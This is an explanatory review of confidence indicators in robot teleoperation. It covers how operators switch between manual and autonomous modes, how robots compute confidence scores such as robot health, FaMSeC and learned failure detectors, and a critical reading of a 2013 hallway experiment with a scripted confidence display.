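# Real-time confidence indicators during robot teleoperation and operators' switching of control modes

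## What does an operator decide when switching a robot's control mode?

Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person at a distance. The robot is usually somewhere the person cannot safely go, such as a damaged reactor building, and the operator works from a camera picture on a screen. Many of these robots can also drive themselves for stretches, so the operator has to decide both where to go and whether to drive the robot or let it drive itself, and can switch at any moment. Since about 2012, researchers have run a small number of experiments on whether a confidence indicator helps. This display element shows the robot's real-time estimate of how well it or its sensors are working.

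For example, an operator might control a wheeled robot in a cluttered building, using a screen that shows video from the robot's front camera and a map of its position. In manual mode, the operator steers with a gamepad. In autonomous mode, the operator clicks a spot on the map, and the robot plans a path and drives there, avoiding obstacles. One button on the gamepad switches modes. Partway along the route, an experimenter lays ten cards beside the screen, each picturing two three-dimensional shapes, and the operator has to say whether the shapes are identical or mirror images. In another part of the building, the robot's laser scanner, which it needs to navigate, starts returning noisy distance measurements.

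Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, built this scene in a simulator, as a maze of 11 by 13.5 metres, and got usable data from 23 people. Each person drove the route once by hand, once in the autonomous mode and once with freedom to switch. The averages were:

| | By hand only | Autonomous only | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
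| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time plus 10 seconds per collision | 453.9 | 490.0 | 419.2 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Free switching had the best combined score. It took only about 4 percent less time than hand driving. The larger gain was in collisions, most of which happened when people tried to steer and answer the cards at the same time. The conditions made switching easier, though. The noise and the cards never came at the same time, and everyone had already completed a practice course three times without a collision, under both kinds of disturbance, so they knew how the robot behaved when it was having trouble.

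Workload, in the last row, is the mental and physical demand of the task. It is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire developed in the 1980s. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. Under the procedure in the NASA manual, they also compare these six factors in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that added more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the overall score is the weighted sum of the ratings divided by 15. For example, if an operator rates mental demand 80, effort 60, time pressure 50, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the score is 60, while the plain average is 45. Many studies skip the weights and report the plain average. *Investigating the Task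 Load* (2025) argues for keeping them, since the two versions can differ a good deal in particular cases even where they generally correlate. Scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

### The range of modes, and why operators move along it

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remote driving over rough ground, place four control modes along a range from manual driving to full autonomy. In direct teleoperation, the robot carries out the operator's speed and steering commands. Safeguarded teleoperation adds software that intervenes to prevent collisions. In shared control, the software blends its own steering with the operator's. In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out the task while the operator watches, ready to take over. Some papers call these modes levels of autonomy.

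Experiments usually offer operators only two control modes. *Methods for Developing Trust Models for Intelligent Systems* (Yanco et al., 2016) describes studies in which the robot could be fully autonomous or robot-assisted. In the fully autonomous mode, the robot ignored the gamepad. In the robot-assisted mode, it still steered along its planned path, but the operator had much of the control and could easily override it. The researchers preferred this to a purely manual mode because it kept the operator informed of what the robot was about to do. In these studies, taking over means switching to the robot-assisted mode.

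Operators have good reasons not to drive by hand all the time. In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) describe how operators searching the rubble of the World Trade Center with robots in 2001 made mistakes while short of sleep and working from dusty, poorly lit images. At Fukushima in 2011, power plant workers with only brief training drove robots for hours in protective suits. Rescue operators also have to talk to their team while the robot is moving, so it helps if the robot can operate on its own for a minute.

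The same article explains why autonomy has not replaced them. A partly collapsed building is unstructured and keeps changing, and some decisions, such as whether a victim is alive, need a person. High-consequence industries are also slow to trust autonomous systems. Operators of the Fukushima robots drove them by hand even though the robots had autonomous functions. Current designs are meant to combine autonomy with human control. *MOSAIC*, a 2026 control framework for teams of robots, has the robots work autonomously whenever possible and drops to lower levels of autonomy, down to direct driving, when they need human help.

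Chiou and colleagues report from an earlier analysis that operators drift back to a favourite mode, whatever the robot is doing. Operators also switch when they expect the situation to go badly, or when performance has already dropped. A confidence indicator could plausibly help most with this last kind of switch, by warning operators before the robot's driving gets worse.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

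Research on these choices must distinguish reliability, trust and reliance. Reliability is how often the robot's autonomous behaviour is correct over a stretch of the task. Trust is the operator's attitude that the robot will do its part, which researchers measure by asking the operator after a run or with short questions during it. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, in this case whether they leave the robot in autonomous mode. The operator's control allocation is the pattern of these choices over a whole run.

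Lee and See (2004) argue in their review *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust the autonomous mode and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it isn't worth the effort. The operator's workload and confidence in their own driving also affect the choice. A switch to manual control is therefore weak evidence that trust has fallen, since operators may switch even when their trust is steady.

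Operators' trust can also fail to match a robot's reliability. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, found that drops in a robot's reliability changed operators' trust as well as how often and when they switched modes. But in their regression analysis, trust was more strongly related to operators' own actions than to the robot's performance. If that holds generally, telling operators more about the robot may change their trust less than a designer would hope.

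### Two ways to choose wrongly

At any moment the robot is in one mode or the other, and its autonomy is either working or failing. That gives four outcomes:

| | Autonomy is working | Autonomy is failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator leaves it on** | The robot makes progress and the operator can attend to other work | Misuse: the robot takes a wrong turn or gets stuck |
| **Operator drives** | Disuse: the operator spends effort on driving that the robot would have done well | An appropriate takeover: the robot would probably have done worse than the operator |

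Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, introduced the terms misuse, for relying on automation too much, and disuse, for using it too little. For a robot's operator, misuse means leaving the robot in autonomous mode too long, and disuse means taking over needlessly.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, aided by an imperfect detection program. When students saw the program's answer before giving their own, they relied on it too much, erring 27 percent of the time when it was wrong and 13 percent when it was right. In other experiments, they saw its answer only after committing to their own, and then chose whose answers would earn them a reward.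 Of those who learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81 percent still chose their own answers. Finding soldiers in photographs is very different from driving a robot, but the order in which students saw the program's answer and gave their own went along with opposite errors, which is a reason to doubt that a display will push operators in only one direction.

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that whether people rely on a machine depends on how reliable it seems compared with how reliable they believe they are themselves. Both are estimates, and people tend to overrate their own ability. Operators therefore won't use a machine more when its reliability improves unless they believe it has become more reliable than they are. Dzindolet and colleagues add that people stay in the mode they started in because switching takes effort. In experiments by Lee and Moray that they review,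 people running a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant rarely changed which parts they ran by hand within a session, even after failures.

### When taking over pays

Suppose a robot is driving itself towards a junction where a wrong turn costs 20 points. Yanco and colleagues used this penalty for passing an obstacle on the wrong side, so that people would have a reason not to leave the autonomous mode on regardless. The remaining numbers are invented. The operator takes the wrong turn 5 percent of the time, and taking over costs effort worth 2 points. Write r for the robot's reliability, here its chance of turning the right way. Leaving the robot alone then costs 20(1 − r) points on average, and taking over costs 20(0.05) + 2, or 3 points. Taking over pays when

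20(1 − r) > 20(0.05) + 2,

which is to say when r is below 0.85. Between 0.85 and 0.95 the robot is a worse driver than the operator, but not by enough to repay the effort of stepping in.

Wrongly staying in autonomy can lose more points than needlessly taking over. At r = 0.99, a needless takeover loses 2.8 points. At r = 0.5, staying in autonomy loses 10 points, 7 more than taking over would. An operator who doesn't know how well the robot is doing therefore has some reason to take over.

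The threshold also depends on how far ahead the operator looks. If the choice covers the next five junctions, the operator spends the 2 points of effort only once, and taking over is worthwhile as soon as r falls below 0.93. If handing control back takes another 2 points, doing so is worthwhile over five junctions only when r is above 0.97. Between those values, it is best to stay in the current mode, whichever it is, so some of the reluctance to switch that experimenters observe may be sensible.

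All of this assumes that the operator knows r, but the operator sees only a camera picture and the robot's recent movements, which may look normal until the wrong turn. Suppose the robot is right 99 percent of the time on two thirds of the junctions and 50 percent of the time on the rest. Its average reliability is about 0.83, so an operator who knows only the average, and treats each junction as a separate choice, should take over every time and lose 3 points a junction. An operator who could tell the good stretches from the bad would take over only in the bad ones and lose about 1.1 points a junction on average. The difference, nearly 2 points, is the most that a confidence indicator could be worth in this example, before subtracting the effort of reading it. A real indicator will be worth less the further its displayed number is from r, which depends on how the robot computes that number.

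Some operators' screens already show something similar to a confidence indicator, but cruder. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2025) presents an interface for rescue robots that changes its whole colour scheme with the control mode, so that the operator does not mistake one mode for another. The interface also summarises the state of the robot's components as green, orange or red. This status shows whether the components are working, but not how likely the robot is to turn the right way at the next junction, because a robot whose components all work can still misjudge where it is.

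Designers who add a confidence indicator to the screen make two testable claims. The first, about reliance, is that the indicator helps operators make appropriate takeovers sooner, without also taking over more often when the robot is doing fine. The second is that the indicator keeps operators' trust matched to the robot's reliability, so that trust falls when the robot gets worse and recovers when it improves. Either claim could be true without the other, since an operator may learn to press the button whenever a light turns red without trusting the robot any less.

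## How does a robot compute the confidence it displays?

The junction example depended on r, the robot's chance of turning the right way. No sensor measures r, but the robot's software can compute a confidence value by looking for signs of trouble that have already appeared, or by simulating the rest of the task and counting how often it goes well. In some experiments, the researchers write the displayed numbers in advance.

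### Symptoms of trouble

One method borrows from hospital triage, where staff combine pulse, temperature and other vital signs into a single score. Ramesh, Chiou and Stolkin (2021), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, proposed five vitals for a wheeled robot:

- Change in signal strength: how fast the signal-to-noise ratio of the laser scans is changing.
- Velocity error: the gap between the robot's actual speed and the speed an ideal planner would choose, smoothed with a moving average.
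- Acceleration: a sudden drop on a straight stretch may mean that debris is in the way.
- Growth in area covered: how fast the robot is getting further from its starting point or last waypoint.
- Localisation error: the distance between two estimates of the robot's position, one from its wheels and one from matching laser scans to a map.

An S-shaped curve then converts each vital into a probability that the robot will fail. Ramesh and colleagues worked out the curve for velocity error from earlier runs, in which the error was about 0 to 0.01 when the robot drove well and often near 0.07 when it was in trouble. For an error of x, the probability is

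1 / (1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.0685))).

This gives 0.0002 at an error of 0.06 and 0.82 at 0.07, so the curve is close to an on/off switch. They proposed similar curves for the other vitals, whose constants would be found by experiment. The overall probability of failure, P, is the average of the five.

The last step turns P into robot health, using entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.33, and a certain outcome has 0. The health formula uses only the term for failure and adds it up over a window of time:

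health = sum of P × ln(P) over the time steps.

This is the version that Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, tested. The 2021 proposal had the opposite sign, on the reasoning that a robot in serious trouble is predictable and so has low entropy. With that sign, though, health would go up when a single vital went wrong. The 2022 sign fixes this, but not the shape of the curve. Here are four invented cases, each for a single time step:

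| Probabilities from the five vitals | P | Health |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Velocity error at 0.82, the rest at 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.32 |
| Three at 0.90, two at 0.05 | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| All five at 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

One failing vital produces the same health value as three, and a robot with all five vitals failing gets a higher value than a robot with none failing. Health is lowest when P is about 0.37, which is roughly the value of P when two vitals are failing, and it rises as P increases further. Displaying 1 − P instead would avoid this problem.

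Ramesh and colleagues used a different set of vitals in their tests: progress towards the goal, vertical jolts, growth in localisation error, speed, and laser noise. A simulated Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled robot, drove itself across arenas with varying amounts of rough ground and laser noise, 15 times in each condition. Runs took longer when the robot's average health was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The correlation was −0.77 for a real Husky that crossed a high-friction mat and passed obstacles, with 14 runs at each of three levels of difficulty.

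These correlations are high partly because of how health is computed. Two of the vitals measure whether the robot is moving and getting closer to its goal, so a slow run almost automatically has low health. The correlations also use averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether health can warn an operator before a run goes wrong. In the easiest condition on the real robot, health dipped between 20 and 30 seconds into the run, while the robot slowed down to plan a path around obstacles. It then recovered, and the robot finished by itself.

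In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) rescaled health to run from 0 to 1 for display on an operator's screen. A bar was green above 0.7, amber between 0.5 and 0.7, and red below 0.5, with gradual transitions so that small fluctuations would not make it flicker. They chose 0.7 from preliminary experiments. Three of the eight people in their pilot study felt that the colours were sometimes wrong. A different robot would need different constants throughout, since a jolt that a Husky can take might tip over a smaller machine.

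### The indicator's own delay

Smoothing keeps a display steady but delays its response to sudden changes. Suppose the software averages velocity error over the last 10 seconds and turns the display red when the average passes 0.2 metres per second. The robot drives onto loose gravel, and the error jumps from 0 to 0.5 metres per second. After t seconds on the gravel, the window contains t seconds of 0.5 and 10 − t seconds of 0, so the average is 0.05t, which reaches 0.2 after 4 seconds.

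A milder fault, with an error of 0.25 metres per second, turns the display red only after 8 seconds. If the robot spends 10 seconds or more on the gravel, the display stays red for another 6 seconds after the robot leaves it. With a 2-second window, the warning for the original fault would come after 0.8 seconds. But a robot that slowed by 0.5 metres per second for one second to take a corner would then push the average to 0.25 and turn the display red unnecessarily.

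The 2022 vitals have similar delays built in. When the robot stops moving, the probability calculated from its speed is 0.10 after one second, 0.50 after two and a half and 0.90 after four. The probability based on growing localisation error rises by 0.2 a second, reaching its maximum after five seconds.

Experimenters who measure takeover latency need to know these delays. If the display turns red 4 seconds after the robot reaches the gravel, and the operator takes control at 6 seconds, the operator took only 2 seconds to respond to the display. The delays also affect measurements of trust lag, because operators who rely on the display can't lower their trust in response to evidence it hasn't shown yet.

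### Simulating the rest of the task

Vitals describe the robot's present condition. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) point out in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* that vitals don't predict whether a problem will affect the outcome of the task. A robot may lurch over rubble for ten seconds and still arrive on time, or it may drive smoothly towards a blocked corridor.

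Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC, is an attempt to predict the outcome. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, set out its current form, which a journal published in 2025. The robot needs a model of its surroundings that gives the probability of each result of each action. Before starting, its software runs the plan through this model many times and records an outcome z for each run, such as the number of seconds left before a deadline. The user sets a minimum acceptable outcome, z*. The software then calculates two averages over all the runs:

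UPM = average of (z − z*), counting runs below z* as 0

LPM = average of (z* − z), counting runs above z* as 0

UPM and LPM stand for upper and lower partial moment. They measure how far the plan tends to beat the target and how far it tends to miss it. The confidence score, called outcome assessment, is

(UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM).

The score ranges from −1, when every simulated run misses the target, to 1, when every run beats it. Israelsen and colleagues also include a setting, omitted here, that adjusts how steeply the score changes around zero.

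For example, suppose a robot has 60 seconds to reach a doorway, and its software simulates the drive ten times, with eight runs taking 50 seconds and two taking 80. UPM is 8 × 10 / 10, or 8 seconds, and LPM is 2 × 20 / 10, or 4 seconds, so the score is 4/12, about 0.33. If the two slow runs had taken 100 seconds, LPM would also be 8 and the score would be 0, although 80 percent of the runs would still have met the deadline. Because the score depends on the size of the misses as well as their frequency, an operator should not read it as a probability of success. Where only success or failure matters, Israelsen and colleagues suggest counting runs above and below the target instead. With a success rate of p, the score becomes 2p − 1, or 0.6 in both versions of the example.

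A robot can plan well and still have a low score. Israelsen and colleagues' main example is a delivery truck crossing a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. In 10,000 simulated runs of one layout, the gang caught the truck slightly more than half the time even though the truck followed the best possible plan, and the score was below zero. Adding escape routes raised the score.

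Outcome assessment is one of five factors in FaMSeC. The others are:

- Solver quality: how close the robot's planning method comes to the results of a trusted one.
- Model and data validity: how well the robot's model matches what its sensors observe.
- Alignment with user intent: whether the software has turned the user's instructions into the right goals.
- Historical performance: how the robot, or others like it, did on similar tasks.

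Israelsen and colleagues give full calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality, and describe the other factors as harder to calculate. Those factors still matter because any mistake in the model carries over into outcome assessment. If the model leaves out a fallen beam, all the simulated runs may pass through the place where it lies.

Conlon and colleagues adapted the method for use during a task. Once a second, their software compares the robot's measured position with the position its simulations predicted. It calculates a surprise index, the total predicted probability of all positions less likely than the one observed. An index near 1 means the robot is about where the software predicted, and an index near 0 means the robot's position was very unlikely. When the index falls below a threshold, the software simulates the remaining route ten more times and updates the confidence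 score. In simulated drives, the index averaged 0.88 when the model was accurate, 0.16 when it left out a patch of ground that slowed the robot, and 0.08 when it left out a wall.

Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, but computing each new confidence score took 46 seconds on average, during a drive meant to take no more than 60 seconds. Conlon and colleagues did not count this computing time when they assessed the accuracy of the updated scores. An operator would have to wait for each new score with either the robot stopped or an outdated score on the screen. A faster simulator would shorten the wait, as would showing the surprise index immediately, but the index shows only that something has changed, possibly for the better.

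### Values written by the experimenter

According to Israelsen and colleagues, the original version of machine self-confidence, by Hutchins and colleagues, used indicator values that designers hand-coded for each system from their own expertise. An experimenter can script the robot's mistakes as well as the indicator values. The robot takes wrong turns on a stretch of the route chosen in advance, and the indicator drops when the robot gets there. This ensures that the indicator is accurate about the scripted mistakes, but it stays high during an unplanned one, such as catching a wheel on a chair leg.

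Scripting is a reasonable way to study operators because every participant meets the same failure in the same place with the same warning, so researchers can separate the effect of the display from the quality of the software behind it. They can also make the indicator late or wrong on purpose and measure how much worse operators do. But a good result with an accurate script shows only that operators can use good information. It does not show whether real software could supply that information, or whether operators would keep following it after a few mistakes.

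The junction example illustrates how much a scripted display can overstate the benefit of a real one. The robot was right 99 percent of the time at good junctions and 50 percent at bad ones, and a perfect indicator cut the operator's loss from 3 points a junction to about 1.1. If the indicator instead missed 20 percent of the bad junctions and wrongly warned at 10 percent of the good ones, an operator who followed it would lose about 1.8 points a junction, which removes about a third of the benefit.

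### Calibrated confidence

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often things go well. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines this for robots as

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c from 0 to 1,

where C is the confidence that the robot reports and Y is 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it fails. Of all the attempts rated at 80 percent, 80 percent should succeed.

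A common test is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. It penalises poor calibration, but it also rewards a display for separating good moments from bad ones, and operators choosing a control mode mainly need that separation. Compare three displays for the robot in the junction example:

| Shown at good junctions | Shown at bad junctions | Calibrated? | Brier score |
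|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.83 | Yes | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | No | 0.19 |

The display that always shows 0.83 is calibrated, because that is the robot's average reliability, but it is useless for deciding when to take over. The third display has the worst score, yet an operator who learned that 0.40 means trouble could switch at the right junctions. The main argument for calibration is that a new operator can take a calibrated number at face value, whereas learning to read the third display takes practice.

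Neither robot health nor the standard outcome assessment score is calibrated in this sense, because neither is a probability. A health of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of anything. Short experiments also can't establish whether high confidence values are calibrated. A robot that gets 95 percent of its turns right has about a 36 percent chance of making 20 correct turns in a row, so such a run is weak evidence that a displayed confidence of 0.99 is right.

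### Failure detection in learned robots

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that produce movements directly from camera images and a written instruction, with no explicit planner or model to examine. Some of these networks assign a probability to each movement they choose, but this probability works poorly as a confidence value because the network learned to imitate demonstrations, not to predict success.

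The most widely tested detector for these models is *SAFE* (2025). While the robot works, SAFE reads the values in the final layer of the network, just before they become movements, and feeds them to a second, much smaller network that outputs a failure score. The small network learns from recorded attempts labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong. In one version, the score adds up evidence over the attempt and can go well above 1, so a designer could not display it as a percentage.

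The researchers tested SAFE with three robot models, in simulation and on real arms, and kept some tasks out of its training to see whether it worked on new ones. They measured how often a randomly chosen failed attempt got a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50 percent. On the held-back tasks in simulation, SAFE averaged 78 percent. The best alternative, which measured how far the network's internal values were from those in earlier successful attempts, got 74 percent. Two of the models provide probabilities for their chosen movements, and scores based on these got between 55 and 62 percent, depending on how the researchers combined them.

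SAFE also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, which it sets from past results using a method called conformal prediction. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a simple form of this method. Its threshold is the highest failure score reached in any of 19 successful attempts. Another successful attempt of the same kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding that score and setting off a false alarm. SAFE's threshold varies over the course of an attempt, but the reasoning is similar. The guarantee does not limit how many failures the detector misses, and it weakens when the robot moves on to unfamiliar tasks, where an operator would most want it.

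Several 2026 methods try to improve on this. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no recorded failures. It looks for unusual internal values and for movements that contradict those the robot planned a moment earlier. *EqC* (2026) notes that a robot may cope with unfamiliar surroundings, or fail in familiar ones because an object slips, so it judges its detector only by whether the task succeeds. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the probability that the current attempt will succeed, given everything the cameras have recorded so far, which is close to the number an operator would want to see. *CalVLA* (2026) retrains the robot's own network so that its movement probabilities separate successes from failures, with no extra detector.

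A detector can separate failures from successes well and still warn too late. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot arm at many points in each attempt, then restarted from those points to see whether the attempt could still succeed. In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 had any point from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding by carrying on. That rose to 34 when the robot could also let go, back off and try again. They also tested existing detectors, including one modelled on SAFE, with an alarm that made the robot stop and start over. The detectors passed 61 of 75 checks on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but acting on the alarms did not give a better result than ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons, partly because of false alarms. No human operator took part, and a person who could take over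 by hand might save attempts that a restart or a fixed recovery routine could not.

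## Did a confidence display improve operators' mode choices on a real robot?

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), from the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University, tested a confidence display with people driving a real robot along a hallway. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, they concluded that the display changed how operators allocated control, independently of how much the operators trusted the robot. Operators with the display switched modes more often and at better times than those without it. They also took fewer wrong turns, hit fewer obstacles and finished sooner, but their workload was higher.

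The display may well have helped, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference it caused. The people with the display were on average 15 years younger than those without it, and the same team found that younger operators switch modes more readily and allocate control better.

### The hallway course

Yanco and colleagues used the same course for a series of experiments and describe the method in their 2016 chapter. The robot was an ATRV-JR, a wheeled research robot made by iRobot, about 0.7 metres wide with a laser scanner and a camera at each end. The course was in a hallway of a public building. It was 18.3 metres long and 2.4 metres wide, with five boxes about 2.7 metres apart. The gap on either side of each box was 0.9 metres, which left the robot about 20 centimetres to spare. Members of the public walked through during the runs, and a researcher stayed beside the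 robot to ask them to keep clear.

Each run followed a 61-metre path up and down the course, with three U-turns and three crossings from one side to the other. The team designed five such paths, equal in length and similar in difficulty, so that each participant could drive five runs without repeating a route. The robot's top speed was about 0.12 metres per second in both modes, less than a tenth of walking pace, so a run took at least eight and a half minutes.

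Each box had two labels, one on a white background and one on black, and each label gave a direction (left, right or U-turn). The researchers added extra characters to these words so that participants had to read them rather than recognise them at a glance. Participants followed the white labels for the first half of the run and the black labels for the second half, because they would have driven in circles with only one set.

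The boxes also carried barcodes made of reflective tape. The researchers told participants that the robot navigated by reading these barcodes with its laser scanner, that it sometimes misread them, and that they should check its readings. The screen showed each reading and a blue arrow for the robot's planned direction. An attentive operator could therefore compare each reading with the label in the camera picture and catch any mistake without a confidence display.

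Operators had little time to check the robot's reading of a label. A label became legible at about 0.9 metres, which the robot covered in seven and a half seconds at full speed. In that time the operator had to read the label, compare it with the robot's reading and, if they differed, change modes and steer to the other side of the box. The operator was also looking for four mock victims, which were text labels on the walls, and reporting each new one to the experimenter. A confidence display could help by showing operators when checking mattered most.

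Participants chose between the autonomous mode and the robot-assisted mode, in which they could override the robot's steering. Neither mode was on at the start of a run, so everyone had to pick one. The researchers told participants that neither mode carried a reward or penalty of its own. Before the five runs, participants practised once in each mode on a half-length course.

Every 25 seconds during a run, participants answered whether their trust in the robot had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Even the fastest run allowed about 20 answers. The team used the answers to calculate the area under the trust curve (AUTC), a score for the whole run. After each run, participants also filled in two established trust questionnaires and the NASA-TLX. The repeated questions may have reminded people to think about how reliable the robot was. Both groups answered them, so operators without the display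 were probably more watchful than they would be in ordinary use.

### Scores and pay

Participants could earn up to $30 in gift cards: $10 for taking part, up to $10 for their average score over the five runs and up to $10 for speed. A run's score could range from 0 to 100. The main rules were:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Passing a box on the wrong side | 20 points off |
| Missing a victim | 10 points off |
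| First wrong turn in a run | No time added |
| Second, third and fourth wrong turns | 60, 120 and 240 seconds added |
| Average time under 11 minutes 45 seconds | $10 bonus |
| Average time between that and 15 minutes | $5 bonus |

The time bonus also required a score of at least 50. Three wrong turns took 60 points off a run's score, which put it below 50. Four wrong turns added seven minutes, so even a robot that never stopped would have had a time of about 15 and a half minutes, too slow for any bonus. Participants knew which factors counted but not the formula, and after each run they learned what they would earn if all their runs went like that one.

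The team added no time for the first wrong turn so that people had a chance to notice that the robot had become less reliable. Without a display, an operator who took over immediately after the robot's first wrong turn would lose 20 points in each of the three runs in which reliability drops, or 12 points on average over all five runs. The same operator could avoid that loss by taking over as soon as an accurate display changed. An operator who usually waits for two wrong turns would gain twice as much from the display.

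The sums were small. If the score-based pay rose in proportion to the average score, one wrong turn cost about 40 cents. Older participants often said the pay didn't matter much to them, although Yanco and colleagues believe they still wanted to do well.

### Scripted mistakes and a scripted display

The researchers gave the robot each route in advance as a list of positions to drive to, rather than having it read the barcodes, which it couldn't do consistently enough for a controlled experiment. When the robot seemed to misread a barcode, it was following instructions to pass the box on the wrong side. In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of research on trust, Lewis, Sycara and Walker also report that the robot followed a predetermined route and that its failures looked like misread codes.

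The robot's reliability changed at set points on the course, following one of four patterns. In one, the robot was reliable throughout. In the others, it started out reliable, but its reliability dropped early, midway or late in the run for about a third of the distance. That is about 20 metres, so each stretch of low reliability lasted nearly three minutes or more and took the robot past roughly seven boxes. Every participant first drove a fully reliable run and then one run with each of the four patterns, in an order that the researchers varied between participants.

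The display showed the robot's confidence in its sensors at three levels: working as intended, medium or low. The robot was not reading any barcodes, so the researchers must have scripted the confidence levels as well as the mistakes, presumably so that confidence dropped where the robot became unreliable. Participants had no reason to suspect this, because they believed the barcodes were guiding the robot.

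The experiment therefore tested how operators responded to an accurate display, not any software for estimating confidence. The display probably also had none of the delay that smoothing causes. Only seven and a half seconds passed between the label becoming legible and the robot reaching the box, so a four-second delay like the one in the gravel example would use up more than half the time available to avoid a wrong turn at the first unreliable box.

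Sixteen people used the display, eight with semantic feedback and eight with non-semantic feedback, according to Yanco's lecture slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*. Semantic indicators generally use words or symbols that people already understand, while non-semantic ones use marks whose meaning people have to learn. With eight people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between the two versions only if it was very large, about one and a half standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average.) The slides report the feedback results for all sixteen people together.

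### Better choices and more work

The chapter by Yanco and colleagues lists seven statistically significant differences between the people with the display and those without it. With the display, people:

- switched modes more often
- allocated control better
- took fewer wrong turns
- hit fewer obstacles
- finished their runs sooner
- rated their own performance higher
- had a higher workload.

The chapter gives the direction of each difference but not its size, so it's unclear whether operators made one fewer wrong turn per run with the display or one fewer in every ten runs. A designer would need to know this before accepting the extra workload.

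More switching does not by itself mean better switching, as an operator could press the button at random. But good allocation on this course did require some switching. One simple way to score it, used here only as an illustration, is the share of the run that an operator spends in the better mode: autonomous while the robot is reliable and robot-assisted while it is not. Consider a run of 508 seconds at full speed, with low reliability for 169 of them:

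| Operator's choices | Switches | Share of run in the better mode |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-assisted throughout | 0 | 33% |
| Autonomous throughout | 0 | 67% |
| Takes over and hands back, each 30 seconds late | 2 | 88% |
| Takes over and hands back exactly on time | 2 | 100% |

An operator who never switches out of the autonomous mode does fairly well, because the robot is reliable most of the time. Desai and colleagues intended this, and describe the scenarios in their 2012 experiment as challenging ones that forced people to use autonomy. To do better than 67 percent, an operator has to notice both the drop in reliability and the recovery. A confidence display can help with both. Without one, the recovery may be harder to notice than the drop, because an operator who is busy steering has less attention for the robot's readings.

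The other improvements result partly from better mode choices, so they should not count as separate evidence. An operator who takes over when the robot is about to misread a barcode avoids a wrong turn, which also shortens the run. The robot had the same top speed in both modes, so operators could not save time just by choosing a faster mode.

The drop in collisions is harder to explain. In the autonomous mode, the obstacle avoidance software kept the robot from hitting anything on the course, so the collisions must have happened in the robot-assisted mode. A display of confidence in reading barcodes gives no information about the 20 centimetres of clearance beside a box. It could reduce collisions indirectly, if people spent less time steering or steered less hurriedly. But people who were better at driving with a gamepad would have fewer collisions with or without a display.

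Yanco and colleagues suspect that workload rose because operators had more information to take in and changed modes more often. They describe people switching "aggressively" in response to changes in the robot's confidence. If reading the display caused most of the extra work, a simpler display might keep the benefit while adding less workload. But a simpler display would not remove the extra work if most of it came from switching, which the display is meant to encourage. The experiment can't separate the two causes because everyone who had the display was also free to switch modes.

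The extra workload matters more in a real rescue than in a hallway test. A participant who fell behind might miss a mock victim and lose 10 points, but a rescue operator might miss a real victim or stop answering the radio. A robot going the wrong way is also more serious in a rescue, so the display could still be worth the extra workload. The course scores can't show whether it is, because the researchers chose how many points a wrong turn and a missed victim were worth.

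### A fifteen-year age gap

Yanco and colleagues ran the conditions as separate experiments and then compared the results. They explain that there were too many factors to test them all on the same people. Five runs took at least 42 minutes of driving, not counting practice or questionnaires. But this meant that participants were not randomly assigned to use the display, so any difference between the two groups of people could look like an effect of the display.

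According to Yanco's slides, the 12 people without the display had a mean age of 37.4 years (SD 16.3), and the 16 people with it had a mean age of 22.2 years (SD 4.0).

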